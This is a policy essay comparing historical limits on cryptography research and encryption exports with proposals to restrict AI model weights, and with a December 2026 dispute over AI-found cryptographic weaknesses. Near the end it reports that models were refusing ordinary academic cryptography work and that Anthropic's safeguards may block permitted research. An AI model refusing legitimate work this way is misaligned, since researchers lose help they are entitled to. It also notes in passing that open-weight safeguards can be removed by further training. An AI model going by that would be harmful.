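# Historical precedents for banning information on encryption and chemistry, and whether they bear on restricting AI model weights

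## What can be restricted: knowledge, software, materials and model weights

Governments have often tried to stop dangerous technical information from spreading. They have pressed mathematicians to withhold research on codes, required licences to export encryption software, outlawed some instructions for making bombs and drugs, and kept the formulas of nerve agents secret. They have also controlled the chemicals used to make weapons. Only some of these rules are still in force.

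A similar dispute now surrounds the weights of AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies the calculations that use them, are enough to run the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In response, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that such bans were not a useful measure and that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

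Both sides of the argument over restricting model weights cite the older cases. One side cites encryption to argue that nobody can hold back software that people want, and the other cites chemical weapons to argue that determined governments can keep a dangerous technology scarce. Even if both are right about the history, we can conclude little about weights until we know what each government was restricting. A licence to deal in explosives applies to a substance that somebody has to make, ship and store, whereas an order to keep a patent application secret applies to a description, which anyone who has read it can repeat.

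### Encryption and keys

Encryption turns readable data into a form that hides its meaning. The *encryption* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual terms: plaintext for the readable data, ciphertext for the hidden form, and decryption for the reverse process. A simple example is to move every letter three places along the alphabet, so that "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". The algorithm is moving the letters along, and the key is the number three. According to NIST's *cryptographic key* entry, only someone who knows the key can reverse the operation.

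The toy cipher doesn't meet that definition in practice, because it has only 25 possible keys and an eavesdropper can try them all. The Data Encryption Algorithm, a US standard from the 1970s, has a key of 56 independent bits (each a 0 or a 1), which allows 2^56 keys, or about 72 quadrillion. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try, so capping key length limits how much secrecy a cipher can provide. US export controls in the 1990s used such caps.

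A bank can safely use a public encryption algorithm as long as it keeps its key secret. Publishing a good encryption method therefore helps everyone who wants to hide something, including criminals, without exposing any of them. Encryption and model weights are both dual-use, meaning they have legitimate and harmful applications. But weights have no counterpart to the key, so anyone with a working copy has the whole capability.

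### Model weights, open release and hosted access

A language model's weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates a reply to the text it is given. Developers set them by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights as they go. They can then give the public access to the model in two main ways.

With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The developer can watch for abuse and cut off a customer at any time. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) adds that hosted access requires monitoring and considerable resources, and that a research group without its own servers may be unable to provide it.

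In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online, and anyone can download, run and modify the model. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). A developer can also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers, or releasing parts of a system in stages and checking for problems before releasing more.

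A developer cannot take back an open release, for reasons the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) set out in a July 2024 report. A model-sharing website such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights still has a complete, working model and can pass it on. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. A leak has the same effect as a release. Henderson and colleagues recount that Meta offered its Llama model only to people who had applied and accepted its terms, but copies soon appeared on BitTorrent and Hugging Face.

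The developer also can no longer see how people use the model, since they run it on their own machines or on rented ones. The model's safeguards are weaker too. NTIA noted that users can remove them with further training and then distribute the altered version. Users of hosted models also find ways around safeguards, but the developer of a hosted model has more safeguards available and can change them after release.

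### Five targets of control

A government that wants to keep a capability from certain people can restrict the idea behind it, working software, a physical material, a service, or the harmful use. The legal tools differ for each.

US law can restrict ideas through secrecy orders, and govinfo's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets out the procedure. If a defence agency believes that disclosing an invention, such as a new cipher or explosive, would harm national security, it notifies the Commissioner of Patents, who must then withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order normally lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner renews it for as long as the agency affirms that the national interest requires it. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation.

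All of this applies only when somebody has applied for a patent. To stop an author who simply wants to publish, the government generally needs a prior restraint, which is a legal bar that takes effect before publication. American courts start from a strong presumption against prior restraints. The First Amendment Encyclopedia at Middle Tennessee State University gives the Pentagon Papers as the leading case, in which the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in 1971 that newspapers could publish secret documents on the Vietnam War. The government can sometimes overcome this presumption, and a publisher can still face prosecution afterwards.

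The AI example of restricting an idea is voluntary. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings. They drew on the practice in computer security of keeping a serious flaw private until the software's developers have had a chance to fix it.

Software differs from knowledge in that a computer can run it directly. Governments restrict it mainly through export controls, which require a government licence before an item, software or technical knowledge goes abroad or to a foreign person. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American system for dual-use goods. Putting encryption software on a website that people abroad can reach may be an export under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Releasing controlled technology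 or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is also treated as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The regulations don't cover encryption source code printed in a book, but they do cover the same code on a disc unless it is publicly available and its publisher has met some further conditions.

In 2020, BIS used the same tool to restrict exports of software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images, but only if the software met four technical criteria. Henderson and colleagues observed that the rule did not cover general-purpose models, and that one such model was adapted to satellite images in a later demonstration using freely available tools. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that giving someone access to model weights is probably a release of technology. But the regulations exempt published software,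 and an open-weight release looks a lot like publication.

Materials are the most familiar target. Anyone in the business of importing, making or dealing in explosives needs a federal licence under section 842 of title 18, the main US criminal code (TRAC, *Unlawful acts*). Other rules cover precursors, the chemicals from which people make weapons, explosives or drugs. The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip. The United States imposed export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment in 2022. According to Henderson and colleagues, such controls may hinder the training of large models, which requires many such chips, but do not necessarily stop anyone from running or adapting a model whose weights are already available.

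Officials can put pressure on the provider of a service. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for cloud backups to new users in Britain, after press reports that the government had secretly ordered the company to give it access to such data. Providers of hosted AI models are open to the same kind of pressure. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Anthropic disabled two models for all its customers in June 2026 because the Commerce Department had demanded a licence for access by foreigners, and that the department had lifted this restriction by 30 June. The department had imposed it through an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that a specified export now needs a licence.

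The last target is harmful use, which the law usually addresses with a criminal ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), American law makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that it be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it for one. The same section of the law, section 842, requires explosives dealers to hold a licence, however innocent their business. Sharing instructions is illegal under the ban only with that guilty intent or knowledge, so libraries can still hold them.

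Some AI developers attempt something similar by contract. OpenRAIL, a family of licences for published models, forbids uses such as defamation and spreading disinformation. Henderson and colleagues doubted that such terms do much to stop people who intend harm. Somebody has to identify the offender, who may live in a country that does not enforce the licence, and the developer may not have the money to pursue the case.

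### How to judge a restriction

Whether any of these rules reduced access depends on whose access is considered and over what period. Brundage and colleagues thought that limits on the spread of AI code were unlikely to succeed fully, partly because well-funded actors can steal it through espionage. They were more hopeful that better security and more careful disclosure could together reduce the risk from less capable actors. A rule can therefore work against an amateur even if it fails against a foreign intelligence service. It can also work temporarily. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Where equivalents appear that fast, keeping one model's weights private may delay access by months rather than years.

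Much therefore depends on what else is available. Lawyers and officials call it foreign availability when people abroad can get an equivalent from a source the restricting state does not control. Henderson and colleagues similarly point out that if one developer openly releases a model as capable as the closed ones, malicious users can turn to it. A related measure is uplift, the increase in a person's ability to do harm beyond what they could do with what was already available. NTIA based its whole analysis on a version of this idea, which it called marginal risk. By its definition, a risk counts against open weights only if it exceeds the risk from closed models, the risk from other technologies such as search engines, and the risk from weights already in circulation.

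This standard is demanding, and NTIA acknowledged that the evidence to justify restricting a model may arrive too late to restrict it, because most of the research covers models that developers have already released. NTIA also did not think that the existence of one unsafe model made it wise to release another.

Restricting model weights can also hurt people who meant no harm. An open-weight model lets a hospital or a bank process confidential records without sending them to the developer, and lets outside researchers study the model itself. Losing these uses is a harm even if the rule also stops an attack. A rule can also affect people it was not aimed at. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that Anthropic shut out its American customers in June 2026 because it could not check every user's nationality in real time.

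Whether a restriction survived in court is a separate question from whether it worked. The court record also has more gaps than it appears to, because officials sometimes withdraw a rule before a judge has decided whether it was lawful.

Finally, a chokepoint is a scarce input or service that users must obtain and where officials can enforce a rule, such as a licensed explosives dealer or a company that hosts a model. Some obstacles exist even without a law. For example, written instructions in chemistry leave out much of the tacit knowledge, or practical skill, that chemists learn by working in a laboratory.

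Khawam argues that export controls can still work for weights already online, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate because, as Webster notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), open weights are useful only to people with the hardware to run them. NTIA expected large or heavily used models to rely more on commercial data centres, which makes takedown requests more promising against them. Small models are harder to restrict this way. By 2023 an open-source project had Llama models with billions of weights running on a MacBook Pro, and Hedlin reports that some 2026 open-weight models are small enough for a personal device.

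## Pressure on cryptographers to withhold results, 1977 to 1981 and 2026

Ideas have fewer chokepoints than anything else a government can restrict, because a reader can repeat one without a supplier or special hardware. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, faced this problem in the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing work on codes. In December 2026 the agency was again central to a dispute over cryptographic results, which AI companies had found with unreleased models.

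### Public-key cryptography and the Meyer letter

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to agree on a key by some safe route, such as a courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way around this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has a pair of related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a practical system, known as RSA after their initials.

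RSA works by raising numbers to powers and keeping the remainder after a division. Suppose a recipient picks the primes 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes the numbers 33 and 3. To send the number 4, a stranger cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The private key is 7, which the recipient worked out from the primes 3 and 11. An eavesdropper can easily split 33 into its factors, but nobody in 1977 knew a practical way to do the same for the product of two very large primes.

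A foreign government could read all this in a library and build a cipher that the NSA might be unable to break. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium that included several papers on the new methods. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that a member named Joseph Meyer then wrote to IEEE headquarters, warning that the speakers and the IEEE could be prosecuted under the 1976 Arms Export Control Act if the talks went ahead. The law treated military cryptography as a munition, and on a broad reading a public talk about it could count as an export. Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA.

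Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, for advice. Schwartz concluded that publishing cryptographic research did not in itself break federal law. The two instruments governing classified information, an executive order and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, did not seem to cover unclassified work on codes. The arms-export law remained a possible basis for prosecution, but it was not clear that a prosecution would succeed.

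The IEEE went ahead with the talks despite Meyer's letter, though faculty advisers presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind the speakers legally. The government took no action. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that year, denied that the agency had tried to suppress scholarly work, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

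### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The government had a firmer legal basis when researchers applied for patents. An applicant has to describe the invention fully, so the Patent Office sees the details before the public does. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the office shows applications that might affect national security to the defence agencies, and an objection from one of them leads to a secrecy order of the kind described earlier. Orders can cover inventors who have never worked for the government or taken its money. An inventor who discloses the invention anyway can lose the right to a patent and face prosecution. The Act also requires a licence to apply for a patent abroad within six months of applying at home, which stops inventors from avoiding an order by quickly filing elsewhere.

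In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, who taught computer science there. Six months later the Patent Office told Davida that revealing the device's principles to anyone except federal agents could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The Act allowed appeals, but according to Wallerstein the office did not mention any way to appeal, justify the order or say how long it would last.

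Carl Nicolai and fellow engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and wide press coverage. The government withdrew the Davida order in June 1978, about two months after issuing it, and the scrambler order in October.

Unlike Meyer's letter, these secrecy orders bound the inventors while they were in force. But the Act is of little use against someone who publishes first. The inventors of RSA had already described their system publicly when they filed their patent application in December 1977, so a secrecy order would have protected little.

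### The Justice Department's doubts

In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, examined the export rules Meyer had invoked. Its head, John Harmon, wrote to the president's science adviser, Frank Press, that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas private scientists had developed. The rules gave officials no precise standard for refusing a licence and gave refused authors no prompt hearing before a judge.

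Harmon allowed that a system of review before publication might be constitutional if it had narrow guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. The opinion was only advice and did not bind the courts, and the government left the regulations unchanged for the time being. A researcher in 1979 therefore still faced a rule that the government's own lawyers thought it could not lawfully apply to research.

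### Inman's case for restraint and the fight over grants

Admiral Inman made the argument publicly in a speech in January 1979, saying that unrestrained discussion of cryptology would damage the government's ability to gather intelligence and to protect its own secrets.

Wallerstein explains the reasoning behind this. Open publication might give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA would struggle to break, and might alert them to weaknesses in the ciphers they already used. American codes were at risk too, because they stayed in service for decades and a new theoretical result could make machines obsolete earlier than planned. Some encoding equipment still in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on systems meant to last through 2030.

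National security was also an argument against too much secrecy about cryptography. American businesses increasingly depended on electronic communications, and foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with their data. Good commercial encryption would protect against that.

The NSA had some influence over research money. In 1977 an official of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, agreed to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, provided the agency explained any advice to refuse funding. In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest, two of the inventors of RSA. The NSA had decided that openly publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two researchers seek funding from the agency instead.

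The dispute made the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 August. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, saw it as a turning point for mathematicians, who until then had not faced government controls as physicists had since Los Alamos and biologists had since the 1976 rules on recombinant DNA.

The foundation eventually approved Adleman's grant in December 1980, on the condition that he let it review any result that might need classification before he published it, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant, saying that it conflicted with the institute's policy and was unnecessary, because MIT already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on new wording, and Rivest received the grant in September 1981, a little over a year after Inman's letter,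 a delay that is one of the few harms from the episode that can be dated.

### Voluntary review

The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

The group first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the NSA defined it, for review before publication. It rejected this partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. Its members had not sought security clearances, so they could not examine the agency's classified evidence. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary arrangement.

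In 1981 the group recommended a trial in which the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would be free to ignore the outcome or not take part.

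Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. In his minority report, he argued against any restraints, because basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for government controls.

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the process. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and the parties settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein does not describe those papers or the changes. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so for about 46 to go through the process, many cryptographers must have been willing to take part.

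The scheme does not seem to have slowed the field much, at least at first. The programme in IACR's *Crypto 81 proceedings*, from a conference held the same year, includes talks on speech encryption, the security of commercial devices and a new public-key system. Some of the speakers came from Britain and West Germany, where the NSA had even less say over what researchers published. But the programme cannot show whether anyone quietly dropped a sensitive topic, and the review was too new to show long-term effects.

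The NSA worried that a system that relied on authors' goodwill might let through a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough. The agency reviewed manuscripts at the same time as the journals did, which added to the danger because other readers already had copies. It expected the chance of such a paper to rise as more people entered the field.

### What governments and companies confirmed in December 2026

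A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of today's public-key cryptography, including RSA. NIST has therefore adopted standards for post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on different mathematics. Organisations had expected the switch to take years.

On 2 December 2026 the NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which include the government's classified networks, to speed up the move immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in use. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, and that some devices would be difficult or impossible to update.

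The White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) issued a calmer joint statement the same day, saying that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not identify the affected systems. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster migration.

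Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave more detail on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings, and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they found the weaknesses. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

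Three days later, Anthropic placed new limits on customers' use of its Claude models for cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*, dated 8 December, prohibits using the models to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, or to solve the mathematical problems that its security relies on. The safeguards apply to every customer, including those Anthropic has vetted for security work. Customers can still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code. But Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards may block permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and overlapping research in number theory and computational complexity.

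### What the press reported

The evidence for the alleged request to stop research is weaker. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a *New York Times* story of 3 December based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to halt their cryptographic research and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency.

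VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on 6 December that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. According to the article, the administration had asked for a pause, but it was unclear whether every company had agreed. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

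The NSA responded on 8 December, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, published a timeline of the dispute that day. According to Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the agency said it was working with the companies to protect their research and staff from foreign spies, and denied wanting to slow technological progress. In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, but they argued for continuing to test what their models can do in cryptography. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

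Grubbs's timeline also includes a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive AI-assisted research, limits on what commercial users could do, and privileged access for itself to discoveries. None had been announced as policy by 8 December, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that only government bodies and national laboratories might be allowed to use certain dangerous AI capabilities, such as breaking encryption.

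The secrecy makes all this hard to check. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the outside experts who knew the findings were, as the author understood it, sworn to secrecy, and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. NIST, responsible for the civilian standards, issued one brief statement on 3 December that named no algorithms.

### Delay for repairs, and Grubbs's objection

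There is a good case for withholding the findings for a time, as with a serious software flaw. A flaw in widely used mathematics takes longer to fix than one in a single program, because many organisations have to replace software and some have to replace hardware. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods now, attackers could start targeting everyone who had not yet upgraded. They could also try to decrypt messages they had already collected, which no later upgrade can protect.

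This benefit lasts only until somebody else finds the same weaknesses, and Anthropic and OpenAI themselves point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. But a few months could be valuable if organisations use them to migrate. The companies can also withhold the details without halting their search for weaknesses, so that defenders still know how urgent the repairs are.

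Grubbs objects mainly to limits on the tools. Grubbs accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate but argues that broad restrictions would be a catastrophe for public research and would give the NSA something it has sought at various times for half a century. Grubbs writes, "The NSA could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot". Colleagues had already reported that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks before.

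The essay predicts harm to industry first. Engineers need to understand the new attacks, find vulnerable systems and design replacements, and the best models could help with all three. Large companies may negotiate exemptions that start-ups and independent researchers cannot get. The damage to universities would come more slowly. Some cryptographers would move to Europe and others to AI companies, where they would work increasingly in secret, and good students from abroad would choose other countries.

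Anthropic expects the safeguards to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions on its Opus model. Grubbs's objection could still hold, because cryptographers are such a small share of Claude's users that the safeguards could block much of their work and barely change the total.

The predictions about emigration are guesses, and Grubbs made them on the day the new rules appeared. The worry about repairs has better support, since Anthropic concedes that its safeguards, which also cover attacks on the post-quantum replacements, may block the design of new cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on 5 December that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". If outside researchers cannot use the strongest models in those attempts, the public will have to rely more on the AI companies and the government to confirm that the replacements are sound. Anthropic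 could reduce this problem by letting vetted academics do such work, but each exemption would enable more people to find a dangerous result.

### How the two episodes compare

The researchers of 1977 mostly wanted to publish new ways of protecting messages, which did not expose anyone's existing messages. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding results that weaken protection people already rely on, so publishing them early could harm those people. The argument for temporary secrecy is therefore stronger in 2026 than it was in Davida's case.

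The results are also easier to keep secret in 2026. In 1977 the authors were academics who wanted to publish, and their manuscripts were already with colleagues and conference organisers. The NSA could warn them, try to influence their funding or ask for their cooperation. In 2026 a few companies hold both the findings and the unreleased models that produced them, and they can refuse requests for similar results from anyone who uses their hosted models. Anyone who received a secrecy order in 1978 had a statutory right to appeal and to claim compensation, whereas Anthropic's customers can report a mistaken refusal only to Anthropic.

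Rediscovery is a serious problem in both cases. British government cryptographers secretly worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography between 1970 and 1974. Researchers at Stanford and MIT found the same ideas by 1977 without knowing of the earlier work, which the British government did not disclose until 1997. This happened even though the field was small, with only a few dozen cryptographers in the early 1980s by Wallerstein's count.

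In 2026 at least two companies found weaknesses independently, and VandeHei reported that Google had also made some progress. The large amount of computing power required may limit the number of rivals for now. But by the British estimate of July 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the closed ones in cyber capabilities. If the gap is similar for this kind of mathematics, someone could repeat the discoveries with an open-weight model, to which Anthropic's usage policy would not apply, before many organisations have finished migrating.

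Most of the earlier restrictions had time limits. Adleman's grant allowed sixty days for review, and secrecy orders expired after a year unless the government renewed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have given no date for publishing their findings. Their own migration should finish by mid-2027, but other organisations may take longer, and messages that adversaries have already collected will stay sensitive for years after that. Anthropic's limits on customers also have no end date. They cover attacks on the post-quantum standards as well as the old ones, so finishing the migration would not remove the reason for them.

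## US export controls on encryption software in the 1990s

The NSA never got the power to review cryptographers' papers before publication. But a published encryption method protects messages only once someone builds it into a product, and in the 1990s American companies made much of the world's software. Diffie and Landau (2005) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials soon realised they could control the deployment of cryptography even if they couldn't control research. They did this through export licences, which also weakened the encryption sold inside the United States, where no law restricted it.

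### The Munitions List and the 40-bit rule

For decades nearly all encryption customers were governments and armed forces, so the US government put encryption on the Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods. A company selling an encryption product abroad had to apply for a licence naming the product and the customer, and the department decided each application on the NSA's advice. This process was workable for a cipher machine going to one foreign ministry, but not for a program sold through shops, because its maker did not know who the buyers would be.

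The Commerce Department, which licensed exports of dual-use goods, had milder rules than the State Department, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study that Congress had ordered. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether comparable products were available abroad, and an exporter could ask a judge to review a refusal. The State Department faced none of these constraints. It could also refuse a licence without giving its reasons, some of which were classified.

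The council concluded that the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent in the long run. The other was to keep the government informed and give it some influence, by requiring companies seeking a licence to show officials how their products worked.

In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the cryptographic software company RSA Data Security agreed on a quicker route for exporting mass-market programs. These programs could move to the Commerce system if they used either of two RSA ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. The public keys used to agree on a secret key could have up to 512 bits. The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions,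 and the foreign offices of American companies could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits.

Companies often had to guess what the export rules covered. The State Department and the NSA claimed control even over programs that contained no encryption but let users plug it in. It was also unclear whether putting a program on an American website counted as exporting it. In a 1994 letter, the State Department suggested that one developer could keep the file in a directory whose name changed every few minutes, and publish the current name beside a notice saying the software was for the United States and Canada only.

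Netscape, which made one of the most popular early web browsers, sold a boxed version in North America with keys of up to 128 bits. People abroad could download the version on its website, so it had only 40-bit keys. Most American users chose the download for convenience and therefore got the weaker encryption too. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not. Marketing and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, although writing them was fairly cheap. Since American computer companies made about half their sales abroad, they had good reason to sell the same weak product everywhere.

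### What 40, 56 and 128 bits meant in practice

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate found a 40-bit key in eight days, using a single $83,000 graphics computer that tried about 830,000 keys a second. Trying every key at that speed would take about 15 days, and on average the right one turns up halfway through.

The 56-bit keys of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) allow 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possibilities as 40-bit keys. The same computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all. An attacker can shorten this by splitting the search among more computers. But a 128-bit key has 2^72, or about 4.7 billion trillion, times as many possible values as a 56-bit key, and no realistic amount of hardware can make up for that.

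Several teams demonstrated the weakness of the shorter keys by breaking test messages in public:

| Date | Key length | Equipment | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations at Berkeley | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers | Under 5 months |
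| July 1998 | 56 bits | Deep Crack, a purpose-built machine costing under $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built Deep Crack to show that DES was no longer safe. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken more than 100 billion billion years.

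Diffie and Landau explain that even 40-bit encryption could cause the NSA trouble, because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to record or discard each message. If only a few people encrypt their messages, those messages stand out as interesting. But if a few per cent of the world's traffic could not be read immediately, an eavesdropper could neither sort nor store it all. So the NSA had a reason to keep encryption of any strength from becoming routine.

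### Pretty Good Privacy

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote a free program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). It encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies appeared on American internet sites, and people abroad were soon using the program.

According to *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the encryption disputes (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. They closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges or giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's source code on paper, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government had not tried to stop it. Prosecutors would have had to explain to a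 jury why the code was a munition when posted online but not when printed in a book.

The State Department told Phil Karn, an engineer, that he could export a cryptography textbook but not a disc containing the code printed in it. Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each challenged the export controls in court.

In 1997 Zimmermann's company used the exemption for print by publishing the source code of a new version of PGP in a set of books several thousand pages long. Once the books had legally reached Europe, volunteers organised by a Norwegian, Ståle Schumacher, scanned and corrected the pages until the program worked. This took dozens of people many hours, so the rule caused some delay. But only one group had to do the work, and everyone else could download the result.

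### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, while prosecutors were investigating Zimmermann, the Clinton administration announced a public alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls with an 80-bit key but still let the police listen in. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, an arrangement known as key escrow. Two agencies would each hold half of the key so that neither could use it alone, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves.

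Security experts, companies and civil liberties groups immediately objected to the Clipper chip, and few people bought it. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls the US government could decrypt. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T, found a flaw that let users keep the chip's strong encryption while preventing the government from decrypting their calls.

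The administration then proposed escrow for software, with private companies holding the keys, and offered to ease export controls for firms that adopted it. Kehl and colleagues recount that the European Commission rejected the idea in 1997 as bad for privacy and trade and probably ineffective. The same year, a group of leading cryptographers, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, concluded that any such system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than ordinary encryption.

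### The retreat, 1996 to 2000

In May 1996, a National Research Council panel reported that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. The finding was awkward for the administration because thirteen of the panel's sixteen members had received security clearances, many had worked in government, and opponents of the controls had expected them to take the government's side. The report recommended letting companies export DES easily and raising the limit as technology improved, though the panel did not want to abolish the controls. In a statement that Gillogly (1996) reposted to a mailing list, the panel said that the existing policy could "at most delay encryption's spread".

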